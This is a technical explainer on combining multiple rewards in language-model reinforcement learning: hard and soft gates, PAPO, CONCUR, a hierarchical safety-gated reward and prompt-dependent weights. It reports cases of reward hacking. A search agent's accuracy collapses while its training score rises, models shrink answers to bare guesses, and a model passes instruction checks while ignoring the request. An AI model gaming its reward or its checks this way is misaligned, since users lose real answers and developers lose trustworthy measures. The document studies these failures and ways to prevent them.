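The researchers choose the reward with the smallest $D_k$ as the anchor because they expect a reward with an easy shortcut to push the model towards responses it would almost never have written before, such as the same negative number every time. They then discard the copies and start the joint training from the original model.

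The direction of the KL divergence matters because the reverse KL used here averages over responses from the trained copy, which include any new behaviour, while the forward KL averages over responses from the original model, which almost never include it. If 5% of the copy's responses show a new behaviour and the rest are unchanged, the forward KL is at most 0.051, however unlikely that behaviour is under the original model. The reverse KL keeps growing as the behaviour becomes less likely under the original model.

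This method selected correctness in every experiment. The copies trained on auxiliary rewards moved 2.8 to 23 times as far, per token, as those trained on correctness. With the forward KL, the method would have wrongly selected brevity for the 4B model, where the divergence was 0.15 for brevity and 0.68 for correctness.

Low drift shows that a reward leads to familiar behaviour, which isn't necessarily what the designer wants. For example, if the model always writes in English, every response earns the same reward for doing so. All advantages are then zero and the copy doesn't drift, so the method would choose this reward as the anchor. The gate would always be open, and the other rewards would add up as if there were no gate. A valuable reward, on the other hand, may require a large change in behaviour if the original model is bad at the task. Li and colleagues acknowledge that low drift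 doesn't guarantee that a reward matches the designer's aim.

The method also requires one additional training run per reward, and it assumes that exactly one reward should have priority. Li and colleagues leave open what to do when several rewards are primary, or when none is.

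## What does a hard gate throw away, and can a softer rule keep it?

A hard gate ignores the auxiliary reward on every response that fails on the primary one. This protects the primary reward, but if nearly every response fails, training may have no signal left to learn from. When only some fail, the gate still gives those failures no auxiliary reward, even if some are more useful than others.

### When the gate stays shut

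Suppose a model gets a hard type of problem right on 1% of attempts. About 92% of groups of eight rollouts then contain no right answer, and with a gate those groups contribute nothing to training. This does no harm if the auxiliary reward is for brevity, because in those groups it would only favour quick guesses. The loss matters when the auxiliary reward is for a skill the model needs to succeed. An agent that can't yet write a valid search request will rarely find an answer, so a gate withholds the reward for learning to write one.

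*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training: What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) describes both the benefit of a gate and this danger. The book records training runs on one or a few GPUs, including one in which a 4-billion-parameter model learned to answer questions by searching Wikipedia. The reward was the sum of five terms: the answer's F1 score, a bonus for answers supported by the retrieved passages, and penalties for the number of searches, for repeated searches and for malformed requests.

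Early in training, the agent's answers exactly matched the reference on about 26.8% of test questions. By step 1,000 this had fallen to 19.9%, although the training score was around 0.50 and 88% of answers looked well supported. At step 1,302 the responses grew so long that they hit the length limit. Verma doubled the limit, but the collapse returned at step 1,416, which suggests that the reward was the cause. The early tests used only about 36 questions per dataset, so the exact size of the fall in accuracy is uncertain.

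Verma then made the four behaviour terms, whose sum is $b$ here, depend on the F1 score $F$:

$$R=F+F\,\sigma(F)\,b,\qquad \sigma(F)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-F}}.$$

The multiplier $F\,\sigma(F)$ is 0 for a completely wrong answer, 0.31 for an F1 of 0.5 and 0.73 for a perfect answer. The practical benefit of this smooth gate is that a partly right answer earns part of the behaviour reward. Verma argues that the gate keeps the reward differentiable, but policy-gradient training doesn't need that.

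Verma reports that the gate stopped the reward hacking. In a later test without the gate, however, the run performed worse but didn't collapse. Verma concludes that gating improves the quality of training but doesn't by itself determine whether a run collapses.

The gate switches off the penalties as well as the bonus, so an agent that gives a completely wrong answer gets the same reward whether it searched once or twenty times.

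### Getting the first successes

Verma warns that a gate stops reward hacking but can cause a cold start, in which the reward stays at zero because the model never succeeds. Verma's first serious training run had no gate, but the task was far too hard for the model, and the reward was zero for 156 steps. A gated reward would also stay at zero on such a task.

The book recommends three remedies. The first is a supervised warm start, which trains the model on worked examples until it sometimes succeeds. If this raised the success rate from 1% to 20%, the share of groups of eight with at least one right answer would rise from 8% to 83%. The second is a curriculum that begins with easier problems. The third is partial credit, such as an F1 score instead of an exact match, which scores some wrong answers higher than others and partly opens a smooth gate.

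Partial credit can itself be hacked. When Verma trained the search agent on F1 alone, it made many needless searches and collapsed by about step 600. A score for intermediate steps helps only if a program can check that those steps bring the model closer to a right answer.

A model can still be learning when many of its training steps have zero reward. Verma trained a 32-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics, and about 70% of the steps had zero reward because every answer in those batches was wrong. Verma almost stopped the run before noticing that the average reward on the other steps was 0.48 and that the model was learning from them.

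For agents that fill in web forms, Verma suggests gating only some rewards. Rewards for valid requests and safe behaviour, and penalties for repeating the same action, always count. Rewards for progress count when a program confirms the progress, for example by checking that a field contains the right value. Rewards for efficiency count only after success or confirmed progress. Failed attempts still provide a signal this way, but the agent can't earn much by clicking around without finishing the form.

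### Rewarding only joint success

Taking the minimum or the product of the two rewards is stricter than using a gate. With pass-or-fail rewards, both rules give A, B, C and D scores of 0, 1, 0 and 0. A is a correct answer with full working, but it scores the same as a wrong one. GRPO gives B an advantage of +1.73 and the other three −0.58, so training makes A less probable. In a group without a response like B, every score is zero, even if most of the answers are right.

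The minimum and the product differ when rewards are continuous. A response that scores 0.5 on both rewards gets 0.5 from the minimum and 0.25 from the product.

In Li and colleagues' brevity experiments, the minimum rule shrank answers to nine tokens. The two Qwen3 models solved 14.2% and 21.9% of problems within four attempts, about as many as with a plain sum and far fewer than with TAG. Guessing was probably the easiest way to earn both rewards. Before training, only 0.6% of the smaller model's responses were both right and short, but by the end of training its bare guesses were right 12.5% of the time.

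Strict rules make more sense when a response is worthless unless it meets both conditions, which is why some developers multiply safety and helpfulness scores.

### Shrinking the primary advantage without reversing it

*Priority-Preserving Advantage Aggregation for Multi-Reward Policy Optimization* (Yuan, Diao and colleagues, 2026) proposes a softer rule, Primary Advantage Policy Optimization (PAPO). PAPO applies the auxiliary reward to every response but limits how much that reward can counteract the primary one.

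They call it "advantage priority inversion" when a large auxiliary advantage outweighs a primary advantage of the opposite sign. This happened under GDPO in the earlier group of eight answers (four long and right, three long and wrong, one short and wrong), where the short answer's advantage of +2.65 for brevity outweighed its −1 for correctness.

PAPO also starts by standardising each reward within the group. Let $A_p$ be a response's primary advantage, $A_a$ its auxiliary advantage and $\alpha$ the strength of the auxiliary signal. Leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the rule is

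$$A=\begin{cases}A_p+\alpha A_a & \text{if the signs agree or either is zero,}\\[4pt] A_p\left[1-\tanh\!\left(\dfrac{\alpha|A_a|}{|A_p|}\right)\right] & \text{if the signs are opposite.}\end{cases}$$

For positive inputs, tanh rises from 0 towards 1 but never reaches 1. The factor in square brackets is therefore always positive, so an opposing auxiliary signal can shrink the primary advantage almost to zero but can't change its sign. When the conflict is weak, tanh is close to its input, so the rule is almost the same as adding the two advantages.

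A final step standardises the combined advantages within the group. With $\alpha=1$, the running example gives:

| Response | Correctness | Brevity | Plain sum | PAPO | PAPO, final | GRPO with gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (right, long) | +1 | −1 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.30 |
| B (right, short) | +1 | +1 | 2 | 2 | 1.40 | 1.51 |
| C (wrong, short) | −1 | +1 | 0 | −0.24 | −0.17 | −0.90 |
| D (wrong, long) | −1 | −1 | −2 | −2 | −1.40 | −0.90 |

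PAPO puts A above C, unlike the plain sum, and keeps the difference between C and D, which the gate removes. But A is only 0.33 ahead of C, compared with 1.21 under the gate, while C is 1.24 ahead of D. So for this group, training separates short wrong answers from long ones more strongly than it separates A from C. A smaller $\alpha$ corrects this; at $\alpha=0.3$, A is 1.35 ahead of C and C is 0.56 ahead of D.

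Verma's experience suggests that rewards standardised separately still need a priority rule of this kind. Verma tried four versions of separate standardisation on the search agent's five rewards, and none did better than the gated sum. Verma thinks that giving every reward the same spread diluted the signal from correctness.

### Where the protection ends

PAPO preserves the sign of the primary advantage only until the final standardisation. Before that step, it gives the long right answers in the group of eight +0.64, the short wrong answer −0.01 and the long wrong answers −1.38. Standardisation subtracts the average of −0.20 and rescales, which raises the short wrong answer to +0.20 and the right answers to +0.89. Training then makes the short wrong answer more probable, though it reinforces the right ones more strongly.

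Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that a sign can change at this step. They don't count it as a priority inversion, because the right answers stay ahead of the wrong ones. But the sign determines whether training reinforces or suppresses a response. This response would have had an advantage of −1 without the brevity reward, and a gate would also have given it −1.

The rule doesn't help when every response in the group has the same primary reward. If all four responses to a prompt are wrong, their primary advantages are zero and the rule keeps the auxiliary advantages in full. The final standardisation then cancels $\alpha$, so the model has the same incentive to guess as it does under GRPO with a small weight. Yuan and colleagues discard groups without "effective reward variation", but that prevents the problem only if they don't count a difference in length alone as variation.

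The same gap would matter more if safety were the primary reward. If every response in a group were equally unsafe, PAPO would reinforce the most helpful of them, while a gate would reinforce none.

With continuous primary rewards, the guarantee covers only pairs of responses on opposite sides of the group's average. Suppose two responses are both above average. The first has a primary advantage of 1.0 and an auxiliary advantage of 0, and the second has 0.5 and 1. With $\alpha=1$, their totals are 1.0 and 1.5, so the response with the lower primary score gets the higher total.

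### Combining advantages token by token

Unlike GRPO, PPO estimates a separate advantage for each token. A step in a solution can therefore improve one objective and harm the other, even if the finished response does well on both. Yuan and colleagues apply their rule to each token separately.

This requires separate predictions for the two rewards. The value model gets two outputs, called heads, one predicting the remaining primary reward and the other the remaining auxiliary reward. For reward $k$, let $r_t^k$ be the reward received at token $t$, and $V^k(s_t)$ the prediction from the unfinished response $s_t$. The advantage comes from how the prediction changes as the response continues:

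$$\delta_t^k=r_t^k+\gamma V^k(s_{t+1})-V^k(s_t),\qquad A_t^k=\sum_{l\ge 0}(\gamma\lambda)^l\,\delta_{t+l}^k.$$

The constants $\gamma$ and $\lambda$, both between 0 and 1, control how much later changes count. Suppose a token begins a shortcut that lowers the predicted chance of a right answer from 0.7 to 0.5 but raises the chance of staying within the length limit from 0.4 to 0.7. With $\gamma=1$ and $\lambda=0$, only this immediate change counts, so the two advantages are −0.2 and +0.3. A plain sum would favour the shortcut by 0.1, but PAPO gives it about −0.02. PAPO finally standardises the advantages over the training batch, which can change the sign again.

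Each head learns to predict its own reward, and the two are combined only when training updates the policy. A single head that predicted the combined number would lose information, because many different pairs of advantages give the same combined number.

### What the experiments compared

Yuan and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on about 17,000 competition problems. The primary reward was for a correct answer, and the auxiliary reward was for keeping the response to at most 8,000 tokens. Their GRPO runs sampled four responses per prompt.

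The PAPO paper calls GDPO a gating method, but the version it tests only standardises correctness and length separately, without the gate that Liu and colleagues added in some of their runs. None of the baselines in the mathematics and tool-use experiments used a gate, so the results don't show whether PAPO works better than gating.

The table shows averages over six mathematics benchmarks, first when the model always chose the most probable token and then when it sampled tokens. Each cell gives accuracy and then the share of responses within the token limit.

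| Method | Most probable token | Random sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 53.4% / 56.7% | 53.9% / 56.6% |
| GRPO | 51.0% / 81.2% | 52.5% / 96.9% |
| GDPO | 50.9% / 77.6% | 52.3% / 97.7% |
| PAPO with GRPO | 59.9% / 87.6% | 60.0% / 89.9% |
| PPO | 43.6% / 76.9% | 50.1% / 95.1% |
| PAPO with PPO | 56.6% / 80.3% | 59.1% / 83.4% |

When the models always chose the most probable token, PAPO did better than GRPO on both accuracy and length. With random sampling, PAPO was still more accurate, but 10% of its responses exceeded the length limit, compared with 3% for GRPO. Some of the accuracy gain may therefore come from longer answers, as it may in Liu and colleagues' gated runs.

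Small test sets also inflate the average gain. The 2024 and 2025 AIME sets have 30 problems each, and AMC has 40. PAPO solved 21 problems from AIME 2024 and GRPO solved 14, and that difference of seven problems accounts for 3.9 points of the 8.9-point average gain. On the two largest sets, OlympiadBench and MATH-500, PAPO led GRPO by 4.3 and 5.4 points when the most probable token was picked at each step, but by only 1.5 and 1.3 points with random sampling.

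Separate value heads account for little of the improvement under PPO. Adding the heads alone raised mathematics accuracy from 54.5% to 55.7%, and adding PAPO as well raised it to 61.1%. This comparison appears to weight the benchmarks by size.

In the tool-use experiments, the auxiliary reward encouraged fewer calls to external tools. The test had 2,700 tasks, some of which the model could solve without them. Qwen3-8B's accuracy was 84.2% before training, 87.7% with GRPO and 89.9% with PAPO. Its calls fell from 1.40 per task to 0.33 with either method. On the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, PAPO was more accurate than GRPO (81.1% compared with 76.0%) but used slightly more calls per task (0.44 compared with 0.38).

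Yuan and colleagues also trained two models that handle images and text, with safety as the primary reward and helpfulness as the auxiliary one. They report that PAPO had the best safety results of the methods they compared, and the best or nearly the best helpfulness. These runs used the token-level version, so they did not test the case where every response in a rollout group is unsafe.

### Preserving the order of graded scores

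Leng and colleagues use a gate that still distinguishes some failures from others. If the primary score, which runs from 0 to 1, is below 0.5, the auxiliary score can't exceed it. A program that passes 30% of its tests can therefore earn up to 0.3 for being short, while one that passes none earns nothing. When the primary score is pass-or-fail, this rule is the same as a hard gate.

Their method, CONCUR, goes further by changing the standardised auxiliary scores so that, within a group, a response with a higher primary score never has a lower auxiliary score. It finds the closest scores that satisfy this condition by averaging neighbours that are out of order. If three essays have primary scores of 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9 and standardised auxiliary scores of 0.2, −1.3 and 1.1, the first two auxiliary scores both become −0.55 and the third stays at 1.1.

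The default version also gives the same auxiliary score to all responses with a perfect primary score. Leng and colleagues added this condition because only the auxiliary reward separates the answers in a group when all of them are right. Suppose all eight answers in a group are right, but one scores 0.01 lower than the others on length. Standardisation gives that answer −2.47. This is a bigger penalty than the −1.87 a wrong answer gets in a group where half the answers are right and earn the full length reward.

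In the running example, this condition gives A and B the same advantage, so CONCUR no longer favours the shorter correct answer, although an ordinary gate would. During training, the length scores of correct mathematics answers got worse.

Accuracy improved, however. Compared with GDPO on the same gated rewards, the default version raised the average mathematics score from 41.3 to 48.8 for Qwen3-4B, from 46.6 to 56.4 for Qwen3-8B and from 50.2 to 56.5 for OLMo-3-7B. Its average over 15 benchmarks in mathematics, code, instruction following and writing was more than four points higher for all three models. (The method called PAPO in Leng and colleagues' comparison is a different one with the same abbreviation.)

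The mathematics runs do include a true hard gate, since wrong answers earned no reward for length under either method. But the improvement came from ignoring length among right answers, so it is not evidence that rewarding some wrong answers more than others would help.

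## How does a hierarchical reward with a safety gate and format modulation work?

A designer with more than two rewards can combine several of these rules in one formula. In the system that Paunova proposed in December 2025, a gate handles safety, a weighted sum combines the content rewards, and format only scales the result. Two other models choose the weights for each prompt and look for conflicts in its wording. The system is the fullest published example of such a hierarchy, but the evidence for it has serious gaps.

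### Four scores from one reward model

Paunova sorts the demands in a prompt into four kinds. Semantic demands concern whether the content is right, and structural demands concern how the response is organised. Format demands cover length, style and presentation, and meta demands cover safety, tone and suitability for the audience. The quadratic-equation request described earlier contains one demand of each kind.

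A single reward model produces a score for each kind. A 7-billion-parameter language model, the encoder, reads the prompt and the response and turns them into a list of 4,096 numbers, $h$. Four small output layers, called heads, then compute the scores:

$$R_i=W_i^\top h+b_i .$$

Each head has 4,096 weights in $W_i$ and one constant, $b_i$. The four heads add 16,388 parameters in total, so this takes much less compute than running four separate reward models.

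The training data consist of 180,000 pairs of responses from public datasets. Three annotators judged each pair four times, choosing the better response in each respect or declaring a tie. Training then fits the Bradley–Terry model, the usual model for preference data, to each head:

$$P(y_A\text{ is better than }y_B\text{ on aspect }i)=\sigma\big(R_i(y_A)-R_i(y_B)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

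On validation data, the heads' accuracy ranged from 79.6% for structure to 91.3% for format. Paunova describes the heads as uncorrelated but also reports a correlation of 0.35 between them, so their scores partly overlap.

### The combination rule

The four scores become one reward as follows:

$$R=\begin{cases}-5 & \text{if } R_{\text{meta}}<0.7\\[2pt] (w_{\text{sem}}R_{\text{sem}}+w_{\text{struct}}R_{\text{struct}})\,(0.8+0.2\,w_{\text{fmt}}R_{\text{fmt}}) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

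Unlike the correctness gates described earlier, this gate replaces the whole reward, so an unsafe answer gets −5 even if it is otherwise excellent. For other responses, the first bracket is the content score and the second is the format modulation, which scales the content score but can't reward a response without content.

Paunova's GitHub page for *Constraint Decomposition for Multi-Objective RLHF* has an example with scores of 0.92 for semantics, 0.85 for structure, 0.30 for format and 0.95 for meta. If every weight is 0.25, the content score is 0.4425, the format factor is 0.815 and the reward is 0.36. The page gives the total as 0.70 without stating the weights. With weights that add up to 1, the rule can produce 0.70 only if content gets about 95% of the weight.

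The rule multiplies the format score by its weight before computing the format factor. With a weight of 0.25 and format scores between 0 and 1, the factor ranges only from 0.8 to 0.85, so the worst formatting lowers the reward by about 6% compared with the best. Paunova states that the factor ranges from 0.8 to 1 and that bad formatting therefore lowers the reward by at most 20%. But the factor could reach 1 only with a format weight of 1, which would leave no weight for content and make the reward zero.

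In the mathematics example, correctness can serve as the content score and brevity as the format score. The table shows each response's reward, with its GRPO advantage in brackets:

| Response | Factor from 0.8 to 0.85 | Factor from 0.8 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A (right, long) | 0.80 (0.94) | 0.80 (0.77) |
| B (right, short) | 0.85 (1.06) | 1.00 (1.21) |
| C (wrong, short) | 0 (−1.00) | 0 (−0.99) |
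| D (wrong, long) | 0 (−1.00) | 0 (−0.99) |

*Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* points out that format modulation is the same as a gate when content is scored pass or fail. Li and colleagues' TAG with $\lambda=0.25$ also multiplies correctness by a factor of 0.8 to 1. Both rules differ from a hard gate when the content score is continuous, because format then counts for more as the content improves.

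A modulator with a small range can still have a large effect. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* multiplies the reward by $1/(1+\alpha\,\ell/\bar\ell)$, where $\ell$ is the response's length and $\bar\ell$ the group's average. In the chat experiments, $\alpha$ was 0.00133, so a response twice the average length lost only 0.13% of its reward relative to one of average length. Yet Qwen3-8B's responses on Arena-Hard, a chat benchmark, averaged 1,178 tokens, compared with 2,343 under plain GRPO, and scored slightly higher. GRPO's standardisation probably explains this, since it enlarges small differences when the responses in a group have similar rewards. Paunova used PPO and subtracted a baseline for each prompt, so a 6% difference would have stayed small unless that training also divided by the spread within the group.

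The gate has the opposite problem, because its penalty of −5 is very large compared with the other rewards. Suppose two of four responses to a prompt score 0.36, one is harmless but useless and scores 0, and one is unsafe and scores −5. Subtracting the mean of −1.07 gives each good response an advantage of +1.43 and the useless one +1.07. Training therefore reinforces the useless response almost as strongly as the good ones.

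The gate can also penalize an unsuitable tone as heavily as unsafe content, because one head scores both. If a user asks for an explanation at high-school level and the response reads like a university textbook, a low meta score could be accurate. The response would then get the same −5 as dangerous instructions.

### Weights that depend on the prompt

The weights can be constant, or a small language model can predict them from the prompt. Paunova trained this weight predictor on 50,000 instructions for which annotators had written down target weights. A second small model, the conflict classifier, gives each prompt a severity $s$ between 0 and 1. The system then adjusts the weights in favour of semantic correctness:

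$$\begin{aligned}
w_{\text{sem}}&\to w_{\text{sem}}+\min(s,\,0.3), & w_{\text{struct}}&\to w_{\text{struct}}(1-0.5s),\\
w_{\text{fmt}}&\to w_{\text{fmt}}(1-0.7s), & w_{\text{meta}}&\to w_{\text{meta}},
\end{aligned}$$

and divides all four by their sum. Suppose the weights for semantics, structure, format and meta are 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2. A severity of 1 changes them to 0.70, 0.10, 0.06 and 0.20, which add up to 1.06. After the division they are about 0.66, 0.09, 0.06 and 0.19. A severity of 0.3 already raises the semantic weight to 0.57, because the bonus stops growing there.

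In this example, the worst formatting lowers the reward by about 5% before the adjustment and by 1.4% after it, so format goes from having little influence to having almost none.

The meta weight doesn't appear in the combination rule. It affects the reward only because the weights must add up to 1, so a higher meta weight leaves less for the others. If the predictor rates tone as most important for a prompt and outputs weights of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.7, a response with perfect scores gets a reward of 0.164. Once a response has passed the gate, a better tone doesn't increase its reward.

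The classifier reads only the prompt. It can learn to recognise a phrase like "concise but comprehensive", but it can't detect when two rewards start to conflict in the responses the model writes. It also triggers the same remedy for every conflict, more weight on semantics, which doesn't help to resolve a request for both exactly five sentences and at least ten. Paunova reports no accuracy for the classifier or the weight predictor.

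### A threshold on a scale without a zero

Bradley–Terry training doesn't fix the zero point of the meta score, so the threshold of 0.7 has no fixed meaning. The constant $b_i$ cancels when the formula subtracts one response's score from the other's, so the training data can't determine it. Adding 1 to $b_{\text{meta}}$ would leave every predicted preference unchanged, but the gate would then accept any response that previously scored above −0.3. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) makes the general point that such scores need separate calibration before they can control a safety gate.

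The score's zero point can also differ from prompt to prompt, because annotators only compare responses to the same prompt. So a score of 0.7 may be good for one prompt and poor for another.

Format modulation has a similar problem. Because it multiplies the content score by a format factor, adding a constant to every content score can reverse a ranking. In a weighted sum, the same constant would shift every total equally and leave the ranking unchanged. Suppose the format factor ranges from 0.8 for the worst format to 0.85 for the best. A response with a content score of 1.00 and the worst format gets a reward of 0.800, and one with a content score of 0.95 and the best format gets 0.808, so the well-formatted response ranks higher. If the reward model's content scores were both 0.5 lower, the rewards would be 0.400 and 0.383, and the well-formatted response would rank lower.

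Negative content scores reverse the effect of format. A response with a content score of −1 gets −0.80 with the worst format and −0.85 with the best, so training would favour bad formatting among poor answers. Mapping the scores to the range from 0 to 1 would prevent this reversal, but the designer would still have to decide which scores count as acceptable.

*Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* solves the problem for multiplication by comparing each response with a reference answer $y_{\text{ref}}$ to the same prompt:

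$$R(y)=\sigma\big(r(y)-r(y_{\text{ref}})\big),$$

where $r$ is the reward model's raw score. Any constant cancels, even one that depends on the prompt. The result is always positive, and a response as good as the reference gets 0.5.

For a gate, a reward of zero should mark the limit of what is acceptable. Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, set this zero point by letting annotators reject all the responses they see. The reward for a response is the logarithm of how many times more likely an annotator is to choose it than to reject everything. A positive reward means the response is acceptable for that prompt, so the standard can be stricter for a factual question than for a creative one. Rho and Lee used the reward to select among finished responses, not to train a model. With this reward, the system let through 70% fewer unacceptable responses in a test with film reviews.

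Another approach is to label responses as safe or unsafe. Safe RLHF (2023) trains its harm score on both comparisons and these labels, according to *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* (2024). The labels push the scores of unsafe responses above zero and those of safe ones below it.

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) found in *Certifiable Safe RLHF* that the comparisons can still distort the scores. In one example, a novelist asks how a character could pick a lock, and the response advises calling a locksmith. Safe RLHF's model gave this harmless response a score of 0.80, which counts as unsafe, while the paper's own classifier, trained only on safe and unsafe labels, gave it 0.05. Pandit and colleagues consider the fault structural because five responses to a prompt provide ten comparisons but only five labels. This imbalance makes such errors more likely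 but not inevitable. The comparisons and labels are compatible, since a model can score every safe response below zero and still rank them correctly.

### What the ablation reports

Paunova tested the system mainly on IFEval, a benchmark from *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023). It has about 500 prompts with checkable instructions, such as writing more than 400 words or mentioning a keyword three times. Paunova reports prompt-level accuracy, which *GAPO* (2025) defines as the share of prompts for which the response follows every instruction.

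The table shows the result of adding the parts one after another, averaged over five runs:

| System | Accuracy | Gain from this step (points) |
|---|---|---|
| One reward score (baseline) | 41.2% | – |
| Four heads, added linearly | 58.7% | 17.5 |
| Gate and format modulation | 64.3% | 5.6 |
| Predicted weights | 69.1% | 4.8 |
| Conflict detection | 73.8% | 4.7 |

The full system also raised accuracy on school mathematics problems from 72.3% to 87.9% and on programming problems from 65.2% to 76.3%. Accuracy varied between runs with a standard deviation of at most 2.2 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the gains. But Paunova reports the improvement on IFEval as 8.97 standard deviations, whereas the figures in the table give about 19.

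More than half of the gain came from the separate heads. Paunova attributes this to each head giving the model a separate gradient, so that a format error mainly affects the format part. That is true while the reward model is being trained, but during reinforcement learning PPO receives only the combined number, as it would from any other reward.

The extra labels may explain more of this gain than the heads do. Paunova says that judging the four aspects takes three times as long as giving one overall preference. Separating the two effects would require training a single score on the same labels. The stated cost of the labels is hard to believe. At $18,000 for 180,000 pairs, three annotators who each spent one minute on each pair would have earned $2 an hour each.

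The ablation added the gate and the modulator in one step, so it doesn't show which of them helped. The result could also depend on the order in which components were added, since predicted weights might help more or less without the hierarchy. Paunova ran no safety benchmark, so the gate's main purpose remains untested.

Elsewhere in the paper, Paunova gives the accuracy of a linear combination as 68.2%, not 58.7%. Both figures could be correct if 68.2% is the accuracy of the full system with a linear sum in place of the hierarchy, because it is again 5.6 points below 73.8%. If 68.2% is the accuracy of the four heads alone, the hierarchy made the results worse. Paunova doesn't say which of the two it measures.

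It is also unclear why the hierarchy helps on IFEval, which mostly tests things like length and keywords. If all weights are 0.25, a perfect format score adds 0.25 to a linear sum but at most 0.025 under the hierarchy, and conflict detection reduces this further. Both steps nevertheless raised accuracy by about five points. The annotators may have counted some length and keyword instructions as content or structure, but the paper doesn't explain the result.

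Paunova also reports accuracy by the number of constraints in a prompt: 89.4% for one or two, 76.8% for three or four, and 34.1% for seven or more. But IFEval prompts contain only one to three instructions, according to *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025). If so, the overall accuracy should be at least 76.8%, not 73.8%, so the breakdown must come from other prompts or a different way of counting.

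The baseline was also weak. Ordinary reinforcement learning raised accuracy only from 38.4% after supervised training to 41.2%. DPO, which trains directly on preference pairs without a reward model, reached 46.8%, and picking the best of 16 responses reached 52.3%. As a rough comparison, *InternLM2 Technical Report* (2024) reports 48.5 on IFEval for a 7-billion-parameter model, averaged over four scores of varying strictness. The baseline isn't implausibly low for a model of this size, but better-tuned reinforcement learning might have closed part of the gap.

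### Passing the checks without answering

A model can score well on IFEval and still give poor answers. Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026) show in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* that a response can pass IFEval-style checks while ignoring the request. When they asked DeepSeek V4 Pro for an explanation containing exactly five numbers, it wrote little more than five digits. The response passed, but judge models rated its quality 2 out of 10, compared with 9.33 for the model's answer to the same request without the constraint.

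Training on the checks made this worse. On IFBench, a newer benchmark of the same kind, the share of responses that met the constraints rose from 27.0% to 44.9%, averaged over five model configurations, while quality fell from 4.51 to 2.96. Paunova's system probably didn't fail in this way, because its reward includes content and its score on MT-Bench, a test of conversational quality, rose from 7.12 to 8.52. But its IFEval gain may not extend to unfamiliar constraints, since *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (2025) found that most models overfit to a small set of constraints.

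Yoon and colleagues' remedy, CALIF, is a small hierarchy with thresholds set for each prompt. Before training, the original model answers the request once with the constraints and once without them. CALIF then computes the per-token likelihood of each answer under that model, given the request alone. The two values set the lower and upper limits of a range. During training, a response within the range gets a bonus of 0.1 if it meets at least one constraint. A response below the range keeps its reward for meeting constraints but gets no bonus. A response above the range gets no reward at all, because repetitive text can be very likely but still bad.

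With CALIF, the models met the constraints on 34.6% of the prompts and their quality score was 4.59, slightly above the starting level. They kept less than half of the gain in constraint following but avoided the loss of quality.

### Code and replication

No independent replication of Paunova's system appears to have been published. *A Taxonomy of Multi-Objective Alignment Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey by Paunova, repeats the IFEval figures without new experiments. Paunova promises complete code, trained models and annotation guidelines in the original paper, but the GitHub page describes prototype code and preliminary results, and it lists neither trained models nor the preference data. Anyone repeating the experiment would have to collect the labels again.

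### Other hierarchies

Several safety papers put format at the top of the hierarchy instead of the bottom. In *GSPR* (2025), which trains a model to classify unsafe content, a response in the wrong format gets zero reward, however accurate its classification. *DeShortcut-Align* (2026) multiplies a safety score by a format score of 0 or 1. *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025) does the same with a safety score for harmful prompts and a preference score for harmless ones. By contrast, *RSafe* (2025) adds the format reward, so a wrong answer in the right format still earns some reward.

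Multiplying a score by zero when the format is wrong is risky if the score can be negative. If a poor response scores −1 in the correct format, breaking the format raises its reward to 0. Designers who multiply scores this way therefore need scores that are never negative.

*ALaRM* (Lai, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used an earlier hierarchy with no separate safety or format rule. It combined a general quality score with a score for one particular aspect, such as factual accuracy. Lai, Wang and colleagues first discarded aspects whose scores often ranked pairs of responses differently from the general score. During training, the remaining aspect score counted only if the general score passed a threshold. They used the function $\sigma$ to make the aspect score positive, so that passing the threshold always increased the reward.

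Lai and colleagues sampled responses from the model before training, standardised their general scores, and set the threshold so that about 30% would pass. This removes the arbitrary constant, but it defines "good enough" relative to the original model. The same threshold also applies to every prompt, so responses to hard questions may rarely reach it.

ALaRM did slightly better than a weighted sum. Averaged over three runs, GPT-3.5 preferred ALaRM's output 54% of the time for long answers and 52% for translations, with standard deviations of 6 and 3 points. Training on factual accuracy alone did about as well as ALaRM on the long answers, which GPT-3.5 preferred 49% of the time.

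*Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* compares thresholds and multiplication more directly. In chat training with a continuous quality score, the researchers replaced their multiplicative length factor with a penalty that applied only above a quality threshold. Every threshold they tried led to lower quality scores than plain GRPO and to responses shorter than the original model's. They blame the sudden change in reward at the threshold. With the length factor, quality matched plain GRPO's and responses were much shorter.

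## Can the weights be learned or adjusted during training?

The best weight for a reward can depend on the prompt. A safety score should have a large weight when a user asks about poisons and a very small one when the user asks for an integral. The best weight can also change as the model learns, because a reward for brevity has little further effect once nearly every response is short. Researchers have therefore tried replacing constant weights with weights that a network predicts from the prompt or that a formula updates during training.

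### A different mixture for each prompt

*Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) introduced ArmoRM, the best-known early example of the first approach. ArmoRM is a reward model built on Llama-3 8B that scores a response on 19 objectives, such as helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. A small second network, called a gating network, reads only the prompt and outputs 19 weights. These weights combine the scores without blocking any of them, so the network isn't a gate in the sense used so far.

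If $g_i(x)$ is the weight of objective $i$ for prompt $x$, the reward is

$$R(x,y)=\sum_{i=1}^{19} g_i(x)\,\big[r_i(x,y)-\lambda_i\,r_{\text{verbose}}(x,y)\big],\qquad g_i(x)\ge 0,\quad \sum_i g_i(x)=1.$$

The subtraction corrects a bias towards long answers. Most of the 19 scores rise with verbosity, so every mixture with non-negative weights would favour long answers. Wang and colleagues chose each $\lambda_i$ to make the corrected score uncorrelated with verbosity on a reference dataset.

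Training had two steps. The first fitted the 19 scores to ratings from eight datasets. The second froze everything except the gating network and trained it on pairs of responses to give the preferred response in each pair the higher total. The weights therefore come from the choices recorded in the preference data, whereas Paunova's weight predictor learned from weights that annotators had written down.

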